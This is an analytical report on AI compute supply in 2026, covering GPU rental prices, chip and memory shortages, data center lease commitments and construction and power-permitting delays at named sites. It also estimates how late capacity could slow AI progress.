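A customer who rents agrees on a price, a number of chips and a period with the provider, tests the machines, copies its data and software to them, and starts training. None of these steps involves construction as long as the provider has chips free. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) counted 36 offers from 34 providers for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The median asking price was $3.53 per chip-hour, but an index of actual deals with specialised rental companies stood at $2.74. At that price, 480 chips, as many as the K2 model trained on, cost

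480 × 30 × 24 × $2.74 ≈ $950,000

for 30 days. A run the size of Beam's, with 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, would cost about $9 million.

Renting compute became more expensive during the year. iXBT reports in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) that rents for the H100 and the newer B200 fell by about 23% in the first quarter and began to recover in April and May. By late October, B200 rents were 120% higher than in January and H100 rents 35% higher, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. iXBT gives increases of 111% and 54% from the same data provider. One likely reason for the higher rents is that companies unable to get enough of the newest chips have turned to older ones, as 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*.

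A shortage of available chips delays even customers who can pay higher prices. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October that the company's cloud capacity had sold out for 2026, most of 2027 and a good part of 2028. Amazon always keeps some capacity for customers without long contracts, but it had "largely sold out all the big chunks", according to CNA's *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* (2026). Jassy has an interest in making demand look strong, but signed customer contracts support his claim.

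A developer can't easily assemble a big cluster from many small rental offers, because a training run needs a fast network between its chips. Even when Meta divided a training job into loosely connected groups of GPUs, each group had about 8,000.

### Buying chips for an existing building

A buyer has to find a data hall with enough spare power and cooling, order chips and network equipment, wait for delivery, and install and test everything. Epoch AI assumes in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that chips start running one or two quarters after delivery. This is a rough guess based on how long AI cloud companies usually take to install chips.

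Contract dates give some idea of how long delivery takes. On 26 October 2026, a group of banks and investors announced $63 billion of financing for Broadcom chips and network equipment, which Anthropic will lease. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that deliveries should begin in 2027. If the first chips arrived in January and took one or two quarters to install, they would be in use between April and July, six to nine months after the announcement. The parties must also have negotiated for some time before October, and later deliveries will take longer.

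Chip deliveries depend in turn on high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that AI chips use and few companies make. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that SK Hynix, a South Korean manufacturer that supplies Nvidia, expects the shortage to last through 2030. Long-term agreements already cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Its chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year for supply in the industry's history, according to CNA's *SK Hynix CEO sees worst-ever memory supply shortage in 2027* (2026).

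Memory makers cannot quickly increase output because they have to build factories too. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* reports that supplies of silicon wafers, the discs that chips are cut from, were more than 20% below demand in March 2026. Adding wafer capacity takes at least four to five years. SK Hynix planned to start building a packaging and testing plant in April 2026 and finish it at the end of 2027, while new Samsung and Micron plants are due in 2028. So a developer that buys chips for an existing hall avoids building a data center but still depends on memory makers' construction projects.

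The 2030 date is uncertain. SK Hynix benefits when customers fear a shortage and sign long agreements, and its operating profit was about 80% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Its shares had also fallen by half since the middle of the year, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow, which could end the shortage early. But buyers outside the industry also expect the shortage to continue in the near term. Jassy doesn't expect it to end in 2027, according to Mint's *Amazon AWS cloud capacity sold out through 2027, Andy Jassy says* (2026).

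Small buyers are at a disadvantage because large ones can secure supplies through long-term agreements. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that one Nvidia workstation chip cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 in 2026. But small buyers can usually rent chips instead.

### Commissioning a new site

A developer that needs a new data center has to secure land, a power connection and permits, construct the building with its electrical and cooling equipment, and then install the chips. It can manage this work itself or sign a long lease with a company that does. Company filings often give the dates of such leases. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, which the data center company TeraWulf disclosed in July 2026. TeraWulf is to deliver the capacity in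 stages across 2027 and 2028, so the wait ranges from about six months for the earliest possible stage to two and a half years for the last.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts to run the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each. At that rate, a 401-megawatt site could run the equivalent of about 370,000 H100s, roughly five times as many as GPT-4.5's training run probably used.

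American companies must also disclose leases they have signed that have not yet begun. A lease begins when the landlord hands over a usable building, so these disclosures show the space companies are still waiting for. Murugaboopathy's *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* added up such leases at five companies in August 2026 and put the future payments at about $1.09 trillion: $329 billion for Microsoft, $279 billion for Meta, $260 billion for Oracle, $137 billion for Amazon and $85 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The total was nearly four times the value of the leases already on their balance sheets.

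*Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) puts the total at about $1.3 trillion by November. Oracle's leases should all begin by its 2029 financial year, but some of Microsoft's don't begin until its 2034 financial year and some of Meta's not until 2036. In December 2025, Bloomberg had put the figure at about $500 billion for a similar group of companies, according to Investor.bg's *Oracle оглавява вълната от наеми на центрове за данни*.

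These sums cannot be converted into megawatts because they add up undiscounted payments over many years (15 to 19 for most of Oracle's leases), and Amazon's figure includes warehouses and aircraft. But they show that the largest companies have already reserved many of the buildings that will open over the next few years, so a new customer has to compete for the rest or wait for later ones.

### Who already holds the capacity

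Epoch AI estimates that the same five companies also owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from the others.

Suppose a new project wants as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, without renting from any of the five. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, and everyone outside the five owned 29% of them, or 5.8 million. The project would need 30% of those. A project of that size would probably have to deal with at least one of the five, and some of them would be its competitors. Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its compute while developing rival models, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

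Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Companies used the rest for other work, such as serving cloud customers and recommending social media posts. The owners could move some of those chips to training without building anything if they were willing to disappoint other customers or had the right to end their contracts.

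### Contracts signed long before the computers exist

Anthropic, a frontier developer, generally buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, Tom's Hardware reports. When demand exceeds what it has ordered, it buys more on short contracts, which usually cost more per unit of compute. On 6 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of Google's AI chips, which it expected to start coming online in 2027. By November, its contractual obligations had reached $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

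Some of these rental contracts depend on buildings that the provider has yet to secure. Anthropic has agreed to pay the cloud company Lambda about $41.3 billion, but either side can cancel $34.9 billion of that if Lambda doesn't secure the lease of a facility in time. Nscale can bill Anthropic only as it delivers working capacity. These terms protect Anthropic from paying for computers that never arrive, but they don't provide replacements. At this scale, the provider takes on the construction project, but the renter still has to wait for it to finish.

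Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is an important exception. SpaceX built large data centers for its own AI work, then began renting out some of the capacity. Cape Fear Advisors report a contract worth $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two SpaceX clusters. At October's H100 rental price, that would pay for roughly 600,000 chips, although a large customer with newer chips would pay a different rate. Anthropic later expanded its agreements with SpaceX and expects full delivery by December 2026. So a developer can get compute at frontier scale without waiting for a new building if an owner is willing to give up some of its existing capacity.

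But few owners have that much to spare, and the customer may not be able to keep it. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. GPT-4.5's training run probably took longer than 90 days, so an owner could take back the chips in the middle of a similar run. The customer would still have its checkpoints but would need another cluster to continue.

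Long lead times slow a newcomer far more than an established developer, even if every building opens on time. A company that signs a contract every six months for capacity that arrives 18 months later gets new computers every six months once the first have arrived. A new project that signs the same contracts gets nothing for the first 18 months.

### Where the boundary lay in 2026

Nobody publishes the size of the largest cluster a new customer can rent at short notice. The table gives rough estimates for late 2026, inferred from the rental offers, Amazon's statements and Anthropic's contracts.

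| Chips needed for one run | Comparable run | Likely wait for a new customer |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | K2, 480 GPUs | days or weeks |
| A few thousand | Beam, 6,144 GPUs | weeks or a few months |
| Tens of thousands | GPT-4.5, 40,000–100,000 GPUs | about 12–18 months, or less if an owner gives up a cluster |
| Hundreds of thousands | none published | one to three years, usually in new buildings |

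The boundary probably lay between several thousand and a few tens of thousands of chips. A project that needed fewer could train on existing computers and avoid construction delays, though not high prices. A larger project had to order well ahead or persuade an owner to give up a working cluster. The boundary also moves with demand. A customer looking for a large cluster in the first quarter of 2026, when rents were falling, probably had a better chance of finding one than a customer looking in October.

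The number of chips a project needs depends on its goal. Pretraining a frontier model from scratch puts a project above the boundary. Improving an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, through post-training may keep it well below. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. A small team can therefore start close to the frontier without waiting for a data center, but only while companies with large clusters keep releasing open-weight models.

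## How AI data centers fall behind schedule

A project that needs tens of thousands of chips usually has to wait for a new data center, so its schedule depends on construction. Most of a data center resembles a solar farm because it consists of identical halls full of identical equipment. Its power supply is more like a dam, because engineers design it for one site and it delivers nothing until it is finished. Two of the four sites described below had computing halls working within a year of the start, while the other two have buildings but no power.

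### The steps of a build

A data center goes through six steps, and developers overlap them where they can.

1. The developer secures land and applies for zoning, building and environmental permits. Every site has its own neighbours, officials and rules, so this step is a one-off.
2. The developer signs a contract for electricity, and a utility connects the site to the grid, often with new lines and substations. This is also a one-off. The wait has grown to 7–10 years in several metropolitan areas, as Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis report in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*.
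3. The developer orders transformers, which bring the grid's high voltage down to a level the building can use, and switchgear, which controls and protects the circuits. A site that makes its own electricity also needs gas turbines, engines or fuel cells. Factories make this equipment in series, but the queues are long.
4. Builders clear the land and put up the shell, meaning the frame, walls and roof. A developer can repeat one design from building to building.
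5. Electricians and pipe fitters install the electrical and cooling equipment, including chillers, the machines that cool the water. This work repeats from hall to hall.
6. Engineers test the power and cooling, a stage known as commissioning, and the customer installs chips and network cables. This repeats from hall to hall too.

Construction is fairly quick. The median American data center takes about 18 months from land clearing to completion, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that the whole process, starting with the land purchase, can take more than four years. If construction takes 18 months of that, more than two and a half years pass before land clearing begins. The consultancy Deloitte also finds that a data center takes a year or two to build, while most new power capacity takes longer.

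Step 3 can decide the finish date, even though its products are standard, because of equipment queues. Business Report gives an average lead time of more than three years for the transformers that connect a generator to the grid. Turbines based on jet engines, ordered in 2025, should arrive between 2028 and 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. One small component can also hold up a whole transformer. Knuhtsen and colleagues give the example of bushings (insulated sleeves around a conductor) for the device that adjusts a transformer's voltage, some of which have quoted lead times of three to five years.

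Large companies therefore order equipment while they are still planning the site, and pay for a place in the queue. Prepayments of 10–15% are now common for on-site power systems. Some companies buy from Chinese manufacturers, and some order factory-assembled electrical or cooling rooms. These methods favour companies that have money early and build often.

The largest data center sites tend to generate some or all of their own electricity. Patrizio (2026) reports in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that such projects make up fewer than 10% of announced sites but nearly half of announced capacity. If 10% of sites hold half of the capacity, they are on average nine times as large as the rest. So the campuses that could hold a frontier training run often also have to build a power plant.

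### Two builds that took less than a year

Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, went from start to working computers in 122 days, which was unheard of at the time, and began operating in mid-2024, according to the energy news site Latitude Media. xAI saved time by converting an existing warehouse instead of building a new shell, and by starting with a grid connection of only 8 megawatts and about a dozen gas turbines on the site. At 1.1 kilowatts per chip, the figure Epoch AI's estimates imply for OpenAI, the 100,000 GPUs at Colossus would need about 110 megawatts, nearly fourteen times what the grid connection supplied.

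The turbines led to complaints about smog and noise. Local officials issued a permit for some of them in the summer of 2025, a year after Colossus opened, and a lawsuit over others was still pending at the end of that year. To match Colossus's 122 days, a developer needs a suitable empty building, turbines that are available now, and regulators who let them run while the permits are in dispute.

Nebius, a cloud company, started its New Jersey campus from bare ground, and the site should eventually have 300 megawatts. The developer, DataOne, had never built a data center in the United States. In March 2025 it planned to finish the first 50 megawatts in four months using precast and prefabricated parts. The announced schedule was slightly slower: 25 megawatts by July, 50 by September and 100 by the end of the year.

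Late deliveries from a few suppliers delayed the project by two months. The shell then went up very fast, but the electrical and cooling work took much longer. Knuhtsen and colleagues tracked the chillers in satellite images. The first 25 megawatts were ready around October, and workers were still installing chillers for the second 25 in mid-December. The data center therefore had about 25 megawatts of energized capacity, meaning capacity with power to run computers, when the plan called for 100. They estimate that the 50 megawatts were complete in January or February 2026, 10 to 11 months after the announcement.

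This overrun was 150–175% against the four-month plan, but 67–83% against the September date, which allowed about six months. Both are well above the 44% average for large dams, although the dams were 2.3 years late on average and this building was four to seven months late. Even at 10 or 11 months, the building took less time than the median project. DataOne was late because it had promised a schedule that almost nobody had met. The later phases have also had trouble, and SemiAnalysis reported in June 2026 that delays at the campus were continuing.

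### Two campuses that are waiting for power

Oracle is developing Project Jupiter, a campus in southern New Mexico, for OpenAI. It belongs to Stargate, the data center program that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced in early 2025. The plan is for 2.45 gigawatts at a cost of about $165 billion. The developers originally planned to start construction at the end of 2025 and have computers running a year later.

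All of the electricity was to come from gas on the site, so the project needed an air quality permit and a new 17-mile pipeline. Both went wrong:

- The developers first proposed two separate turbine plants. Each asked for a limit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the point at which stricter rules begin. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026, the developers withdrew the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it.
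- The pipeline contract promised gas by 15 August 2026. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators ordered a full review. By August the date had moved to February 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*.

In June, Oracle told investors it expected to hand over the campus in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues had already moved their estimate to 2029, because the pipeline company had confirmed in sworn filings that it had no workable alternative route. In September, Oracle formally notified the developer that events beyond its control might delay the project. TradingPedia's *Oracle Moves to Limit Risk on Flagship AI Data Center* (2026) reports that the notice could allow Oracle to suspend some payments if the campus misses a planned start in 2028.

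Events since then have made 2027 look less likely. In October, Oracle was considering bringing gas in by truck (Gentin 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*). The same month, it changed the fuel cell design to cut permitted emissions by about 35% (Oracle, *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%*). The change was meant to answer regulators' questions, but regulators then had to review the new design.

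In early November, when the finished buildings still had no power, the developers of Project Jupiter and the state asked to cancel the public hearing set for December. According to Ashraf's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*, the developers also gave up their right to a decision by 23 November so that regulators would not simply refuse the permit. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reports that the new governor, who takes office in January, plans to pause large data centers on her first day. A start in 2029 would be two to three years behind the original schedule.

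Oracle's other troubled campus is in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where the developer Vantage is building four data centers that need 1.3 gigawatts in total. This campus is supposed to get its electricity from the grid through new high-voltage lines. American Transmission Company (ATC), which runs much of Wisconsin's transmission network, applied to build them in September 2025. Regulators accepted the application as complete in December, which started the legal time limit for a decision. ATC then kept changing the routes, costs and temporary lines, and filed 564 more documents by July 2026. In August, the regulators withdrew their acceptance. *Regulators Force Do-Over For $1.7 Billion Data Center Power Line Plan* (Schulz, 2026) reports that they called the plan a moving target.

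ATC filed a revised application in mid-September, as Kiefer (2026) reports in *ATC restarts push for grid upgrades serving Port Washington data center*. The formal review takes six months, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin regulators send ATC back to the drawing board* (2026). If the regulators again need about three months to accept the application, they would decide around June 2027, a year later than on the first attempt, and crews could not build the line until then.

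Meanwhile, construction of the buildings has gone well, with two enclosed by September 2026, nine months after work began. Vantage had asked ATC for about 310 megawatts during 2027 and expected to need the full 1.3 gigawatts from 2028. With a longer review, partial power would arrive around June 2028 and full power around April 2029, according to TechRadar's *'A meaningful risk'*, which quotes the research firm Aterio. The new application might bring power sooner, since its preferred route follows existing lines almost everywhere. But some landowners still object, and TMJ4's *'We won't stop fighting'* reports that the effect on the delivery date is unclear.

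| Site | Capacity | Early target | Latest status | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Tennessee | roughly 110 MW | – | open since mid-2024, after 122 days | – |
| Nebius, New Jersey, first phase | 50 MW | September 2025 | complete in about January or February 2026 | late equipment, slow cooling and electrical work |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2.45 GW | end of 2026 | no power; SemiAnalysis expects 2029 | gas pipeline and air permit |
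| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 2028 for full power | two buildings enclosed; full power perhaps in April 2029 | approval of power lines |

At both campuses, the power supply design changed while officials were reviewing it. When a regulator is working to a legal deadline, a design change can restart the review. ATC lost a year this way before anyone had built anything to the old design.

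### Why the totals disagree

Four cases are too few to show how common such delays are. The firms that count delays report numbers that seem to conflict because they measure different things.

In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate (2026), since renamed Currence, estimated that 30–50% of the data center capacity due in 2026 would not open before the end of the year. Its list covers 777 projects worldwide, each larger than 50 megawatts and announced since January 2024. About 140 of them, with at least 16 gigawatts, were due in 2026. Only 5 gigawatts were under construction, according to Latitude Media, and a quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get power. Patrizio's article in July repeats the figures of 777 projects, 16 gigawatts and 5 gigawatts, so the estimate people were quoting in the summer was based on the state of the sites in the winter.

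Many headlines misstated the estimate. Some, such as Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026), reported late capacity as late projects. Others said that half of all data centers had been cancelled or delayed, although Sightline had found only nine cancellations, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

SynMax, a company that analyses satellite images, found that about 40% of American projects due in 2026 would miss their dates by more than three months, the Financial Times reported in April. Its analysts look for cleared land, the first structure and the finished building, and compare the progress with the promised date. One site SynMax describes was due on 30 June 2026. Crews cleared the land in September 2025 and put up the first structure the following March, and in late April they were still working on the shell. At the median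 pace of 18 months, the site would open in March 2027, about eight months late.

In October, the brokerage Bernstein judged as credible about 35% of the entire American data center pipeline planned for all years, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs*. This estimate concerns whether sites will be built at all.

SemiAnalysis reported that, over the six months to June 2026, its forecast for year-end capacity moved by only about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that they and others lease. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that Sightline's list consists mostly of publicly announced megaprojects from inexperienced developers. They left such projects out of their 2026 forecast from the start and put them in 2028 or later.

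| Firm | What it counts | What the number measures | Result | What the firm sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline (now Currence) | 16 GW due worldwide in 2026 | capacity not open by the end of the year | 30–50% | tracking of data centers and power projects |
| SynMax | American projects due in 2026 | projects more than three months late | about 40% | satellite tracking of construction |
| Bernstein | all planned American capacity | capacity that is credible | 35% | investment research |
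| SemiAnalysis | its own forecast for the end of 2026 | change in the forecast in six months | about 1% (owned), under 5% (leased) | data center forecasts |

These results can all be true at once. Suppose developers promise 16 gigawatts for December 2026, a forecaster expects only 9 from the beginning, and exactly 9 open. By Sightline's measure, 7 of the 16 gigawatts are late, or 44%, but the forecaster has nothing to revise. If another 2 gigawatts open in February, SynMax's three-month threshold would exclude them, and the late share would be 5 of 16, or 31%. A forecast can therefore stay stable even when developers miss their schedules.

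All four firms have products to sell, and they benefit from different conclusions. Sightline published its estimate in a press release for a new newsletter. When it became Currence, it launched a product that tells customers which projects are real, according to CTVC's *The IPO boom is back, baby!*. SynMax writes for investors about earnings at risk from late sites and invites them to request a demonstration. SemiAnalysis has the opposite interest because it sells a competing forecast, and it praises its own model at length in its article on these counts. The developers also have a stake in whether their sites appear late. OpenAI and Oracle told the Financial Times that their sites were on schedule, and PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* reports that four companies in all said so.

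Sightline's own figures support part of SemiAnalysis' criticism. If 30–50% of the 16 gigawatts were late, between 8 and 11 gigawatts would open in 2026. But Sightline found only 5 gigawatts under construction in February and gives 12–18 months as the typical build time, so a project that had not started by then could hardly open by December. Either many of the other projects had started without Sightline noticing, or the late share should have been closer to 69% (11 of the 16 gigawatts). Knuhtsen and colleagues say many had started. In their satellite data, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction.

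### What the figures from late 2026 show

A complete comparison of promised and opened capacity is not possible until the year ends, but several reports from the autumn are relevant to the dispute.

InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026) reports an estimate by the market researcher datacenterHawk that the largest cloud companies' own capacity worldwide grew from 30 gigawatts in 2025 to 39 by the third quarter of 2026. If this means operating capacity, these companies added nearly twice as much in nine months as Sightline had seen under construction worldwide. Some of the increase probably comes from campuses announced before 2024, which Sightline leaves out. This supports SemiAnalysis on the size of the denominator.

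datacenterHawk's other figures are less useful for judging delays. Leased and built space in shared data centers reached 77 gigawatts, compared with 51 for all of 2025, but that total mixes finished buildings with signed leases. The share of space standing empty fell from 3.5% to 1.8%. That shows customers taking capacity as soon as it exists, and it would look the same whether builders were punctual or late.

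One of SynMax's examples can be checked. It is an OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas, planned to have ten buildings and 1.4 gigawatts and due in the second half of 2026. In April, SynMax reported that satellite pictures showed six cleared plots and one building under way, and it thought one building might be ready by the end of the year. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that construction was well advanced by October. But the campus had a permit for only 709 megawatts of gas engines, less than half of what it needs, until Texas approved 2,582 megawatts in November. The full campus is therefore very unlikely to have had its planned power in 2026. OpenAI seems to have been building fast, as it said, but SynMax still seems to have been right that the campus would be late.

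The consultancy Rystad Energy makes the most useful comparison because it excludes speculative projects before looking for delays. Developers have announced 300 gigawatts in the United States for 2027–2030, of which Rystad expects 121, or 40%. It still expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the realistic capacity for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year (Rystad Energy, *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline*, 2026). Rystad, like SynMax, counts a project as delayed if it starts at least three months after its planned date. Its forecast conflicts with Knuhtsen and colleagues' claim that the serious projects are on schedule, though they were writing about 2026 rather than 2027 and 2028.

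The share was similar in 2025. Of the 110 projects on Sightline's list for that year, 26% were late and another 10% had quietly changed their target dates, so about 36% missed the original date. This figure counts delays that happened, whereas the 2026 figures are predictions. Given 36% for 2025, SynMax's 40% for 2026 and Rystad's nearly one third for 2027–28, it is reasonable to expect about a third of large projects with a firm plan to open at least several months late. By comparison, eight out of ten large dams were late, although that figure includes delays of any length.

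SemiAnalysis was right to reject the headline that half of 2026's data centers were being cancelled, and right that the list behind it was a poor guide to what the biggest companies would build. Sightline was right that developers' promised dates are unreliable. Forecasts of how much compute will exist should start from sites under construction, but anyone with a contract with a particular developer should expect a sizeable chance of delay.

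Bernstein's 35% estimate of the share of credible projects is close to Rystad's 40%. It is also close to a Wood Mackenzie figure in T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth* (2026), which puts a third of the 241-gigawatt American pipeline under active development at the end of 2025. These low shares are less alarming than they sound because, as Latitude Media explains, developers announce several projects in parallel to see which gets permits and power first. A company that announces three sites but needs only one will drop two thirds of its pipeline without losing any compute.

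The research firm IIR Energy expected 37 gigawatts to open in the United States in 2027, but in early August 2026 crews had not begun clearing land for about 20 of them. A project started then would finish in February 2028 if it took the median time. SynMax therefore expects a 2027 total in the low 20s of gigawatts, made up of the 17 gigawatts already started and a few faster builds. ABI Research (2026), which counts sites due in any year, says that the 70 gigawatts under construction will largely go ahead as planned and that most of the risk lies in the 276 gigawatts still in planning.

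### Build times and what they measure

Epoch AI measures how long the largest American AI data centers, such as xAI's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate sites, take to reach two milestones. It counts from when satellite images or permits show land clearing or construction, and does not use developers' promises. The first milestone is first operation, when a site shows a live electrical load, or finished buildings with cooling and power in place. The second is when the whole campus has at least 1 gigawatt of power.

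Outsiders usually can't see exactly when a data center's computers start running, so Epoch AI assumes that a site begins operating 150 days after its roof is complete. If the cooling or power equipment isn't there by then, Epoch AI moves the date later, until it sees evidence of the equipment. For example, if the first two buildings at Port Washington had complete roofs in September 2026, the 150-day rule would have them operating in February 2027. With partial power not arriving until June 2028, they would stand idle for about 16 months, which Epoch AI would count as part of the build time.

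Build times from different sources are hard to compare because they start and stop at different points.

| Figure | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | work in an existing warehouse | first computers online | 122 days |
| Epoch AI's default for fitting out | roof complete | first operation | 150 days |
| First phase of Nebius in New Jersey | announcement | 50 MW complete | 10–11 months |
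| Currence's typical build | start of construction | completion | 12–18 months |
| Median in Business Report | land clearing | completion | 18 months |
| Upper range in Knuhtsen and colleagues | land purchase | delivery | more than 4 years |

Epoch AI's sample also differs from the others because it contains campuses by the richest developers that have gone far enough to appear in satellite images. It leaves out any project that failed to get land or a permit, and it measures build time from a point when those steps are mostly over. The dates come from occasional images and filings, and some of the 1-gigawatt dates are based on projected rather than observed power. The measurements are therefore good evidence of how quickly a well-funded company can build once it has permission, but weak evidence of how long a new organisation would need from the day it decides to start.

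Build times don't measure lateness, because they run from the start of construction and aren't compared with a planned schedule. In SynMax's review of 138 projects due in 2025, Meta built the fastest single project, using unusual fabric-covered structures, but its 11 projects took longer on average than the industry's. SynMax concludes that the construction method matters more for speed than the company does. That doesn't conflict with Sightline's finding that delays are worst among small and new developers, because a company that builds slowly can still finish on schedule.

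### Which conditions for long slips apply

The checklist of eight conditions for long construction slips gives different results for the halls and for the power supply.

| Condition | Halls and their equipment | Power supply of a large site |
|---|---|---|
| Work starts before the design is settled | sometimes | often |
| Parts or conditions are unfamiliar | rarely | sometimes |
| Most tasks lie on one chain | no | yes |
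| Nothing works until every part is in place | no | mostly |
| Many parts share a supplier or design | yes | yes |
| Faults appear late and are hard to undo | rarely | rarely |
| Waiting is expensive | yes | yes |
| Promoters gain from early dates | yes | yes |

The halls clearly meet three of the conditions. They also share a problem with ITER when chips change during construction. At Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, a redesign for a new generation of Nvidia systems contributed to the delay, along with permits and bad weather. Two other developers, TeraWulf and Cipher, extended their delivery schedules slightly after Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack altered the designs. But these changes added only months. Crews can replace a broken chiller without taking the building apart, and a fault in one hall doesn't stop work in the next, so the first 25 megawatts in New Jersey could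 run while workers were still fitting out the second.

The power supply meets five or six of the eight criteria, depending on the site. A pipeline or transmission line carries nothing until its last section is complete, and every hall depends on it. Port Washington might get partial power early, which would ease the problem a little. Delay is especially expensive here because the chips lose value while they sit idle. Some leases also let customers cancel if the building is late, and Cipher agreed to pay the first $359 million of extra costs when it asked for more time.

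Only one of the eight conditions concerns anyone outside the project, and that one covers suppliers. At Jupiter and Port Washington, a land office, a federal agency, two state regulators and groups of landowners had to agree, and the developers had not settled what they were asking for. No part failed and no ground gave way at either site. The checklist understates this risk for data centers because it comes from a fusion reactor and from dams, which had already resolved most of these matters when their schedules began to be measured.

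Waiting for permission causes the longest delays in these cases, but it is not the most common cause of delay. Rystad estimates that slow construction will delay far more of the capacity expected for 2027–28 than political pauses on permits will, and only 16% of that capacity still needs approval. Building and electrical work may therefore cause most delays of a few months, while power lines, pipelines and permits may cause most delays of a year or more.

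Large cloud companies protect themselves against the second kind by holding land in several places and building wherever approvals come first, while a developer with only one site has to wait. When opposition grows at one site, the cloud companies often withdraw the proposal before a vote, move to a friendlier county or submit a different design, as Knuhtsen and colleagues describe.

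## From a late data center to slower AI progress

A late data center slows AI progress only if it leaves the developer with less compute and the developer cannot make up the difference. The final training run may then have to use fewer chips, so it takes longer or produces a weaker model. Researchers may also run fewer experiments and take longer to find better methods, which hurts later models more than the next one.

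### A year in which 40% of the new compute is late

Suppose a developer plans to increase its compute 2.5 times in a year, from 1 unit to 2.5. At the end of the year, 40% of the 1.5 new units have not arrived, so it has 1.9 units. If compute was due to grow smoothly, the plan had 2.5^t units after t years, and 1.9 units were due at

t = ln(1.9)/ln(2.5) ≈ 0.70 years.

The developer has 24% less compute than planned, and its compute is 0.3 years (about 3.6 months) behind schedule. If compute drives half of progress, and better algorithms drive the other half and stay on schedule, progress is only about 1.8 months behind.

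Half is a reasonable round figure for compute's share of the combined growth from compute and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms triple the value of compute each year. If compute grows 2.5 times a year, its share is ln(2.5)/(ln(2.5) + ln(3)), or 45%. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would make the share 59%.

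The result depends on several other assumptions:

- Compute was due to grow by the same percentage every month. If equal amounts were due each month instead, the plan had 1.9 units after 0.6 years, and the developer is 4.8 months behind.
- The developer cannot rent a replacement, and one unit of compute is as useful as another wherever it is.
- Each doubling of compute, or of what algorithms get out of it, adds the same amount of progress.
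- The shortage does not slow the search for better algorithms.
- Models improve as soon as the compute arrives. In practice, a model released in December was trained on chips that arrived months earlier, so customers notice a late site later.

The assumption about algorithms is the weakest, because researchers test new methods on the same chips. If the search for algorithms slows as much as compute does, the whole 3.6 months is lost.

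### How a developer can absorb the shortage

A developer can keep its research on schedule by giving customers less compute than planned. Suppose it had planned to use 60% of its compute for research and training and 40% for serving customers. If it needs 1.5 units for research and training at the end of the year and has 1.9 in total, 0.4 is left for customers, the same amount they had at the start of the year. The developer can therefore avoid a research delay if it doesn't expand its service for a year.

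Taking compute from customers would be expensive in 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, is growing much faster than the supply of compute to produce them. A developer can also do this for only so long, because it can't take more compute than its customers have.

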